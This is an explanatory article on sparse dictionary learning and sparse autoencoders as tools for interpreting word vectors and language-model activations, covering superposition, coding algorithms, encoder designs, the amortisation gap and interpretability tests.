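# Sparse dictionary learning for interpreting language representations, and where it fails

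## What it means to describe a representation with a sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionary learning describes each vector in a large collection as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which it learns from the vectors themselves. The method comes from neuroscience, where *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. Engineers later used it to restore damaged photographs. Researchers have since applied it to language, first to the vectors that represent single words and then to the numbers a language model computes as it runs. They hope each direction will stand for something a person can name, so that a few named concepts could describe a model's internal state.

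### Why single coordinates are hard to read

A vector is a list of numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Word-embedding programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector, typically tens to hundreds of numbers long, and place words with similar meanings close together. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, often thousands of numbers long, that depends on the token and the text before it. "Representation" here means either kind of vector.

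We shouldn't expect any one coordinate of a word vector to measure a property such as how much the word has to do with food. Similarity between word vectors usually means the cosine of the angle between them, and, as *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out, rotating the whole space changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine the same. Even if someone works out what a coordinate means, that meaning may be gone after the next training run, because the space takes a random orientation each time (*Word Embeddings*, 2020). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about networks that take word vectors as input. If you apply a random invertible linear map to the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the network computes exactly what it did before.

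In a language model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, a simple non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual coordinates, called neurons, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports a similar result from a manual inspection of 50 random neurons in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were clearly harder to interpret than directions from a learned dictionary.

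Neurons that are hard to read can still be useful, and some neurons are readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement test. They also found small sets of neurons that encode an intermediate step of reasoning, such as the step from a city to its state.

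### The equation and its vocabulary

The alternative to reading coordinates is to look for better directions. Sparse dictionary learning writes each representation x as

x = Dz + error

Here x has n entries. The dictionary D is a table of numbers with p columns. Each column dᵢ, called an atom, is a direction in the same n-dimensional space as x, usually scaled to length 1. The code z is a list of p coefficients, one for each atom, and nearly all of them are zero. Multiplied out, the equation is x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ + error.

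The support of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. L0 is the number of those atoms, and L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For example, the code (0, 3, 0, −0.5, 0) has the second and fourth atoms as its support, an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5.

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the vectors have dimensions. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives 256 atoms for image patches of 100 pixels as a typical setting. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. Finding a vector's code in an overcomplete dictionary means solving for more coefficients than there are equations, so a vector that has one exact code generally has infinitely many. Sparsity is the rule for choosing among them. Olshausen and Field describe a sparse code as one that uses only the atoms a given input needs.

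In practice neither D nor the codes are given. Training looks for both at once, by making

½ · (length of x − Dz)² + λ · L1(z)

as small as possible on average over the data. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser code. L1 stands in for L0 because minimising a count means searching through combinations of atoms, which soon becomes unmanageable. The limit on the length of the atoms matters too: without it, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

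### Three atoms in the plane

The dictionary with atoms e₁ = (1,0), e₂ = (0,1) and d = (1,1)/√2 is overcomplete by one, since it has three atoms in two dimensions. The vector (1,1) equals both e₁ + e₂ and √2·d, and its exact codes are (t, t, √2(1 − t)) for any real number t.

| Coefficients on e₁, e₂, d | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½, ½, 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 0, 0, 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

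L1 equals 1.41 + 0.59t for t between 0 and 1, and for any other t it is greater than 1.41. Both measures are therefore lowest for the code that uses d alone.

That fact about code length leaves open whether d is a single property or a mixture of two that happened to occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning and might coin the word "sidewalktree". Let e₁ stand for "tree", e₂ for "sidewalk" and d for the new word. Without e₁ in the dictionary, a tree standing alone is √2·d − e₂, or "sidewalktree, no sidewalk", which has an L1 norm of 2.41, compared with 1 for e₁. Lone trees in the data therefore favor a dictionary that includes "tree". If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, no amount of data would separate them.

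Suppose instead that trees alone, sidewalks alone, and the two together are all common. The dictionary {e₁, e₂} is smaller, but {e₁, e₂, d} describes every scene with a single atom. Which is better depends on how heavily we penalize adding an atom to the dictionary relative to using more atoms per scene, and the model that produced the vectors doesn't determine either penalty.

It therefore helps to distinguish atoms from features. An atom is a column of a learned dictionary, and a feature is a property that the representation itself encodes. Papers on sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn both a dictionary and a fast way to compute codes) often call the atoms "features", which assumes that the atoms correspond to properties the representation encodes. It is also hard to say exactly what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat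 + car" looks like a mixture, and they consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind but did not commit to it.

### How the method differs from its neighbours

Several other techniques also describe a data set using a limited number of components. They differ in the constraints they place on the components and the codes.

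Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. There can be at most n of them, and describing a typical vector takes nearly all of them. On patches of photographs, *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) found that principal components spread over the whole patch, while dictionary learning produced localised ones.

K-means clustering sorts the vectors into p groups and describes each vector by the centre of its group. The code therefore has one non-zero coefficient, which is always 1. A text about tennis in England would need its own group, whereas a sparse dictionary can add a tennis atom to an England atom.

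Independent component analysis (ICA) also represents x as a weighted sum of directions, but it requires the coefficients to be statistically independent, and its basic form allows no more directions than dimensions. On image patches, ICA and sparse dictionary learning still yield very similar patterns, and *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports that ICA finds interpretable axes in word embeddings.

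Topic models describe a document as a mixture of topics, each of which assigns probabilities to words. They are fitted to word counts, while a sparse dictionary is fitted to vectors and its atoms have no words attached. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) connects the two by adapting latent Dirichlet allocation, the classic topic model, to vectors and deriving the L1 training objective from it under some limiting assumptions.

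### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

One can fit a sparse dictionary to any collection of vectors, but the linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect a meaningful one for language models. It holds that a model encodes features as directions and combines them by addition. The older evidence for it comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) distinguishes this pattern of differences from a newer formulation, in which each representation is a sparse sum of vectors for its attributes. Peng and colleagues write the newer form as f(x) = Az(x), where x is a text and f(x) is its representation. The columns of A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero.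 For a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal at Wimbledon, the sum would include directions for tennis, each player, events in England and decisive victories.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that features add up linearly to make the representation. The second is that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, can read each feature back out. The first claim does not guarantee the second. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect both. Most of the computation in a neural network is linear, so the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

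Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference stays small if few features are active at once.

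Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Garg and colleagues have since proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one with a linear probe, up to a small error, so for a fixed k, doubling the neurons squares the number of features that can be stored.

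Together the two hypotheses lead to the equation. Linearity gives the sum Dz. Having more features than dimensions makes the dictionary overcomplete and means that features cannot each have their own neuron. Superposition is useful only when few features are active, so z should be mostly zero. Bricken and colleagues drew this conclusion for the neurons of a language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same reasoning.

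The support for superposition in real models is less direct. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. A calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, never present together, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap.

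### The argument in five premises

To get from a trained dictionary to an understanding of the model, one needs all of the following:

1. Representations are sparse sums of directions, up to a small error.
2. That decomposition is unique, apart from the order, sign and scale of the atoms.
3. Training finds it.
4. Its atoms match concepts that people can name.
5. The model uses them in computing its output.

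Each of these can fail without the others. A dictionary might be the best available approximation, come out the same in every run, and consist of nameable atoms that influence the output, even though the vectors also contain structure that no short sum of directions captures. Only uniqueness fails in the example of the tree and the sidewalk, where two dictionaries fit the same scenes and a person could name the atoms in both. Mathematicians can rule out such cases only under certain conditions on the atoms and the data. Even if a unique answer exists, training may miss it, because searching for atoms and codes together can settle on a worse solution.

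A model can use a feature that nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, which might discover a chemical structure that helps prediction but that nobody yet has a word for. An atom can also have a clear name without being something the model uses. Girrbach and Akata regard atoms as themes in the data, which are good for sorting a collection of texts or images but may be poor for steering a model. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they found similar atoms in different models and thought this suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

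## How sparse codes are computed and dictionaries are learned

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, orientation and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that such responses follow from coding natural scenes sparsely. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of atoms and minimised

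(squared reconstruction error) + λ · [S(z₁/σ) + … + S(zₚ/σ)]

Here σ is a scaling constant, and S penalizes activity spread over many coefficients more than activity concentrated in a few. The choices S(u) = |u| (the L1 penalty), log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) all gave similar results.

The training data were 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The 192 atoms started as random patterns. For each patch, the algorithm held the atoms fixed and found the best coefficients. After every 100 patches, it moved the atoms a small step in the direction that lowered the average loss. After about 4,000 steps, most atoms were short oriented stripes that filled only part of the patch. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for coefficients computed with the random starting atoms. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large.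 The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the parts. This showed that the stripes came from the photographs rather than from a bias in the method. The atoms matched simple cells fairly well. They responded to a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse were enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells, though a different mechanism in the cortex could produce the same cells. They also left some properties unexplained, such as the preference of some cells for one direction of motion.

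Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper studied the overcomplete case, in which the coefficient of one atom depends on which others are available. This dependence makes the response to an image no longer purely linear, which they offered as a possible explanation for weak non-linearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells. The dependence is also the main difficulty in computing a code.

### Finding a code for a fixed dictionary

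If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the coefficient of each atom is its inner product with x (the sum of the products of their matching entries). If the atoms overlap, this method counts shared content more than once. For example, with the dictionary e₁ = (1,0), e₂ = (0,1) and d = (1,1)/√2 from the previous section, the inner products with the vector (1,0) are 1, 0 and 0.71, and adding up the atoms with those coefficients gives (1.5, 0.5).

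Trying every combination of atoms is impractical because a dictionary of 256 atoms has about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ sets of ten. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) state in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that finding the best expansion in an overcomplete dictionary is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical methods therefore either choose atoms one at a time or minimise L1 instead of L0.

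Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, chooses one atom at a time. It keeps a residual, the part of x that the code does not yet explain. The residual starts as x.

1. Compute the inner product of the residual with every atom.
2. Select the atom whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the matching multiple of the atom from the residual.
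4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the code has reached its allowed number of atoms.

For x = (1, 0.2), the inner products with e₁, e₂ and d are 1, 0.2 and 0.85. Matching pursuit first selects e₁ with coefficient 1, which leaves the residual (0, 0.2). It then selects e₂ with coefficient 0.2, which reduces the residual to zero.

That run ends quickly because e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular. If we remove e₂ from the dictionary, the first step is the same, but the second has to use d for the residual (0, 0.2), with coefficient 0.14. This leaves (−0.1, 0.1), so the next step lowers the coefficient of e₁ by 0.1 and leaves (0, 0.1). The residual halves every two steps and never reaches zero, although 0.8e₁ + 0.283d equals x exactly. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrate the problem with a similar pair of atoms in the plane. They solve it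 by recomputing the coefficients of all the selected atoms by least squares after each selection. The residual is then perpendicular to every atom selected so far, and in this example the method finishes in two steps.

The extra fitting takes computation, and whether it reduces the total depends on the signal. Using a dictionary of 351 wavelets, Pati and colleagues found that orthogonal matching pursuit needed three to eight times as much computation as plain matching pursuit to reach a given error on one signal. On another signal, an exact sum of three atoms, plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much as the orthogonal form.

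Both forms can make an early choice that they never undo. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) applied matching pursuit to a sum of two tones of nearly equal frequency. It first selected a frequency between the two and used the following steps to correct the error, so the pair never appeared in the code. Chen et al. also constructed a case where the orthogonal form fails. The signal is an equal mixture of ten atoms from a dictionary of 1,024, and each of the other 1,014 atoms contains a little of the whole mixture. Each of those 1,014 has a larger inner product with the signal than any of the ten does, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects all of them before it selects any of the ten. The example is artificial, but a learned dictionary might well contain an atom that resembles a common mixture.

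Basis pursuit chooses coefficients for all the atoms together, taking the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that satisfy Dz = x. Splitting each coefficient into a positive and a negative part turns this into a linear program, which reliable algorithms can solve. Chen and colleagues found that basis pursuit separated the two tones correctly, but on a workstation of the time it took 7.5 seconds for that 256-sample signal, compared with 0.7 seconds for matching pursuit.

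The two approaches can give different answers for the vector (1, 0.2) even when both are applied correctly. This vector is not a multiple of any single atom, so every exact code needs at least two atoms, and three exact codes use only two.

| Coefficients on e₁, e₂, d | L0 | L1 | Method that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 2 | 1.2 | matching pursuit |
| 0.8, 0, 0.283 | 2 | 1.083 | minimum L1 |
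| 0, −0.8, 1.414 | 2 | 2.214 | neither |

With the labels from the "sidewalktree" example, matching pursuit codes the scene as a tree with a little sidewalk, while minimum L1 codes it as mostly a tree with some sidewalktree. The vector, dictionary, error and number of atoms are the same in both cases. The concepts a person reads off a code therefore depend on the coding method as well as the dictionary.

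### Allowing for error

An exact code is seldom desirable. Chen and colleagues point out that the minimum-L1 solution for a typical vector with n entries has n non-zero coefficients, so an activation vector with thousands of entries and no special structure would need thousands of atoms. For noisy data, they instead minimise the same combination of squared error and λ · L1(z) that dictionary learning uses.

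When the atoms are perpendicular, this problem has a solution in closed form, called soft thresholding. Take the inner product of x with each atom, move it towards zero by λ, and set it to zero if it was smaller than λ to begin with. As a formula,

h_λ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − λ, 0)

For overlapping atoms one can apply the same operation repeatedly. The iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats

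z ← h_{λ/L}( z + (1/L) · Dᵀ(x − Dz) )

The vector Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the inner product of each atom with the current residual. L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps from overshooting. Each round moves the coefficients towards a better reconstruction, then shrinks them all a little.

The three-atom dictionary has L = 2. With x = (1, 0.2) and λ = 0.1, the first step gives coefficients of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.37 on e₁, e₂ and d. All three atoms are active because each has a positive inner product with x. On the second step, the coefficient of e₂ drops to exactly zero because the atoms together already supply too much in the direction of e₂. The other coefficients change more slowly. After about thirty steps, the code is within 0.01 of its final value, 0.74 on e₁ and 0.22 on d.

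This code reconstructs x as (0.90, 0.16). It has the same support as the exact minimum-L1 code, but both coefficients are too small because the penalty increases with coefficient size, even when a larger coefficient would reconstruct x more accurately. This effect, called shrinkage, became a practical problem again when people began to train sparse autoencoders.

### Learning the atoms by alternation

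When the dictionary is also unknown, the objective has many local minima, because the best codes depend on the atoms and vice versa. The L1 problem becomes convex when either the atoms or the codes are held fixed, so every local minimum is then a global one. Most methods therefore do as Olshausen and Field did and alternate between computing codes for the current atoms and improving the atoms for those codes.

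Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein's K-SVD (2006) updates the atoms one at a time. It first codes all the training vectors with a method such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which caps the number of atoms per vector. To update an atom, it takes the vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts the other atoms' contributions. It then uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a table of numbers, to compute directly the single direction, with one coefficient per vector, that best fits the remainder. It leaves out vectors that did not already use the atom, so no code becomes less sparse. K-SVD generalises K-means clustering.

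K-SVD goes through the whole data set in every round, which becomes expensive with millions of vectors. Mairal and colleagues' online method, from *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, takes a few vectors at a time. It codes them with an L1 penalty and adds the results to two running totals: A, the sum of zzᵀ, and B, the sum of xzᵀ. With aⱼ and bⱼ as the j-th columns of these tables, it then updates each atom by

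dⱼ ← dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

and scales the atom back if its length exceeds 1. The totals summarise all the earlier vectors, so the algorithm can discard them, and there is no step size to tune. Mairal and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the method approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary gives a first-order improvement. A different starting point may lead to a different dictionary of this kind.

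### Sparse autoencoders

Iterative coding is slow when there are billions of activation vectors to process. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for each code with a single calculation, whose parameters it learns together with the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. W has one row for each atom, and Wx + b gives each atom a score. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the atoms in D plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together by gradient descent on

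(length of x − x̂)² + λ · L1(z)

This is the same as the dictionary-learning objective, apart from the constant vector and the scaling of the terms. But the coefficients can no longer be negative, so a property and its opposite need two atoms unless c accounts for one of them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse inference. "Amortised" means that one function, trained once, produces the codes for all vectors, so the computation used to learn how to code is spread over every later use.

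The ReLU and L1 design soon proved to suffer from shrinkage and from dead atoms, which never become active on any input. ReLU is flat below zero, so if an atom's score is negative on every training vector, its encoder row gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The atom itself gets none either, because its coefficient is always zero. Gregor and LeCun (2010) had already noted in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* that a thresholding function blocks learning where its output is zero. Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead atoms by periodically reinitializing them.

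Later designs mostly change the rule that turns scores into coefficients. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adapted it for language models in 2024 from an older "k-sparse" autoencoder. TopK needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that penalty causes, and the user sets the L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Atoms can still die if their scores are never among the k largest. Gao and colleagues reduced this by starting each encoder row in the same direction as its atom and by adding a second loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the remaining error.

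TopK uses the same number of atoms for every token, though a comma presumably needs fewer than a rare name in an unusual sentence. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and k = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest scores, regardless of which tokens they belong to. After training, a fixed threshold estimated during training replaces the batch limit, because the autoencoder's output for a token should not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

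JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives each atom its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The training penalty is L0 itself. L0 has no useful gradient because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the number of nonzero scores. The method therefore estimates a gradient from the scores close to the threshold.

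The table applies these rules to made-up scores for four atoms on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A: 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Token B: 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU after subtracting 0.5 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |

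ReLU can remove the weak scores only by lowering the strong ones too. Larger encoder weights could compensate, but the L1 penalty discourages them. TopK keeps a weak second atom for token A and drops a strong third one for token B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here because the threshold of 0.5 happens to separate the four largest scores from the rest.

In a large dictionary, the pressure for sparsity can favour narrow atoms that take over cases from a general one. Matryoshka training, which can be combined with any of these rules, addresses this by training several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct x separately, say the first 2,000 atoms, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The loss is the sum of their errors. This encourages the early atoms to stay general, because they have to cover the data without the later ones.

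### The amortisation gap

A one-pass encoder may miss the best code even with a perfect dictionary. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in quality, compared with the best code for the same vector and dictionary. Gregor and LeCun explained the cause with an example from images. Suppose two atoms represent edges of nearly the same orientation, and the image contains an edge that closely matches one of them. A good code uses that atom and not the other. The one-pass encoder activates both because it computes each coefficient without regard to the others. The first step of ISTA in the example above has the same form as this encoder, a linear map followed by a threshold, and it switched on e₂. The second step switched e₂ off because it took account of what the other atoms already contributed to the reconstruction.

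To narrow the gap, Gregor and LeCun built an encoder called learned ISTA out of a few ISTA steps and trained its matrices to predict the optimal codes. They tested it on 10 × 10 patches of photographs with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms, and measured the squared distance between the predicted and optimal codes.

| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
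| Learned ISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Learned ISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Learned ISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

A single step of interaction between the atoms roughly halved the error. An accelerated version of ISTA needed 18 steps to match one learned step with 100 atoms, and 35 steps with 400 atoms. Training helps because the encoder only has to handle vectors like those in the data, while ISTA works for any vector. Gregor and LeCun also used the codes to classify handwritten digits, with a related encoder that updates one coefficient at a time. The error rate was 2.65% with one-pass codes, 2.32% after ten updates and 2.15% with optimal codes. Rough codes were nearly good enough for classification, but reading a concept off each active atom requires more accuracy, because every wrongly activated atom attributes a concept to the input that isn't there.

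O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear encoder followed by ReLU can never close the gap completely. They suppose that N sources produce vectors with M dimensions, where M is smaller than N, and that any combination of up to K sources can occur, with K at least 2. They also assume conditions under which an ideal method could recover the sources, apart from their signs. The argument goes as follows:

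- If source i is active alone, its own score must equal its strength, and every other score must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it.
- If sources i and j are both active, the scores are the sums of the scores for each alone, because the encoder is linear up to that point.
- The score of i must still equal the strength of i. Source j must therefore contribute exactly zero to it, and the same holds for every other pair.
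- The map from sources to scores then has N independent outputs. This is impossible, because the data passed through only M dimensions on the way.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed combination. It does not rule out an encoder that is nearly right on nearly all its input vectors, and O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results of that kind for encoders that start close to the true dictionary. The proof also relies on ReLU, and they did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

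O'Neill and colleagues measured this gap on synthetic data. They generated 8-dimensional vectors from 16 sources, with 3 active at a time, and scored each method by how well its codes correlated with the true ones. When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 sources, 200 dimensions and 20 active sources. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder on the codes and about 10% higher on the atoms.

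In that last experiment, O'Neill and colleagues also kept the autoencoder's dictionary and recomputed the codes by optimisation. This scored about the same as the autoencoder, although the same procedure had given the best codes of any method they tried when it used the true dictionary. Apparently, training with a weak encoder harms the dictionary's atoms, and better coding afterwards cannot repair them. Some researchers have since proposed coding each vector by optimisation during training to make dictionaries more stable. However, the synthetic sources in the experiment were independent of one another, and every vector contained the same number of them, which is unlikely to be true of the features in a language model. When O'Neill and colleagues made some sources much more common than others, iterative sparse coding still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

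They then trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 16,896 atoms and represented 768-dimensional vectors from the model's ninth layer. The iterative method, a locally competitive algorithm in which active atoms suppress others that overlap with them, took 100 steps per batch.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average L0 | Dead atoms | Median explanation score |
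|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (ReLU) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

To compute the explanation score, GPT-4o described each of 500 randomly chosen atoms from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The encoder with a hidden layer did better than the one-pass encoder on error, sparsity and explanation, though twice as many of its atoms were dead. O'Neill and colleagues could not say why its explanation score was high. The iterative method is harder to judge. It used about half as many atoms per token at a somewhat higher error, but that count (L0) depends on a cut-off for tiny coefficients, and the method had not been optimised for data of this size. Nobody knows the true codes for GPT-2, so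 none of these figures measures the gap itself.

Another argument for a weak encoder comes from Bricken and colleagues, who worried that a powerful one might extract properties that the language model itself never uses. A property that takes a long calculation to recover may not be available to the model's next layer, which reads its input linearly. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction excessive, because many layers of attention and non-linear processing have already shaped the vectors. Their better explanation scores show that a stronger encoder need not make atoms harder to understand, but the scores don't measure whether GPT-2 uses the properties the encoder extracts, which was Bricken and colleagues' concern.

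## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors

Researchers applied sparse dictionaries to word vectors about a decade before they applied them to models such as GPT-2. Word vectors are an easier case because each word has only one vector. A data set therefore has tens of thousands of vectors instead of billions, and a person can get an idea of what an atom is about by listing the words with the largest coefficients on it.

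Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) made the first such attempt in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. They took a table of how often words occur together, adjusted for chance, and factorised it into a dictionary and sparse codes with no negative coefficients. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) later defended the non-negativity constraint with evidence from psychology that people describing a thing name a few characteristic properties and leave out what it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

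### The word intrusion test

To measure whether people could make sense of a dimension, Murphy and colleagues borrowed a test from research on topic models. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Choosing a word that is probable in another topic stops people from spotting the intruder merely because it is rare. Judges saw the six words in random order and picked the one they thought did not belong.

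Most people pick "apple" as the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess among car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of judges who find the true intruder, so guessing gives a score of about 17%. The studies of word vectors described below used four top words and one intruder, which raises the guessing rate to 20%.

The test can expose a fault that a quick reading might miss. One topic from the *New York Times* had committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis as its top words, and 87.5% of the judges chose "taxis" as the intruder. Chang and colleagues also found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen documents tended to have less coherent topics, as measured by the test. A dictionary that reconstructs its vectors well may likewise have atoms that nobody can interpret, so reconstruction and interpretability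 have to be measured separately.

### Sparse overcomplete word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead of counts, so their method works with any program that produces such vectors. They minimised

Σᵢ [ (length of xᵢ − Dzᵢ)² + λ · L1(zᵢ) ] + τ · (sum of the squared entries of D)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and zᵢ is its code. The last term keeps the atoms short, in place of the usual limit on their length. They applied the method to four published sets of vectors, including one trained with document-level context and one that combined several languages. The scores in the table are averages over seven tasks. One measures agreement with human ratings of word similarity, and the other six are classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

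| Input vectors | Length | Atoms | Zeros in the codes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| word2vec | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Document context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 |

The codes did better on average for every set, though two of the four lost a little on word similarity. Part of the gain may come from the length of the codes, which gives a classifier ten times as many inputs. The average score for GloVe did rise with the number of atoms, up to 3,000.

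Even with 91% zeros, a GloVe code of 3,000 coefficients has about 270 active atoms, nearly as many as the original vector has dimensions. The sizes of the nonzero coefficients seem to matter little for the tasks. In a second version, Faruqui and colleagues learned codes without negative coefficients and then replaced every positive coefficient with 1. These binary codes scored 0.6 points higher on average than the ordinary ones.

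The intrusion test used the 25 highest-variance dimensions from each set of vectors, before and after sparse coding. Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time in the original vectors and 71% in the sparse codes.

### Why an ambiguous word is a weighted sum

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered an explanation of why an ambiguous word's vector should be a sum of meaningful parts. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, yet it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors we would get by labelling every occurrence of "tie" with its sense and training a separate vector for each sense.

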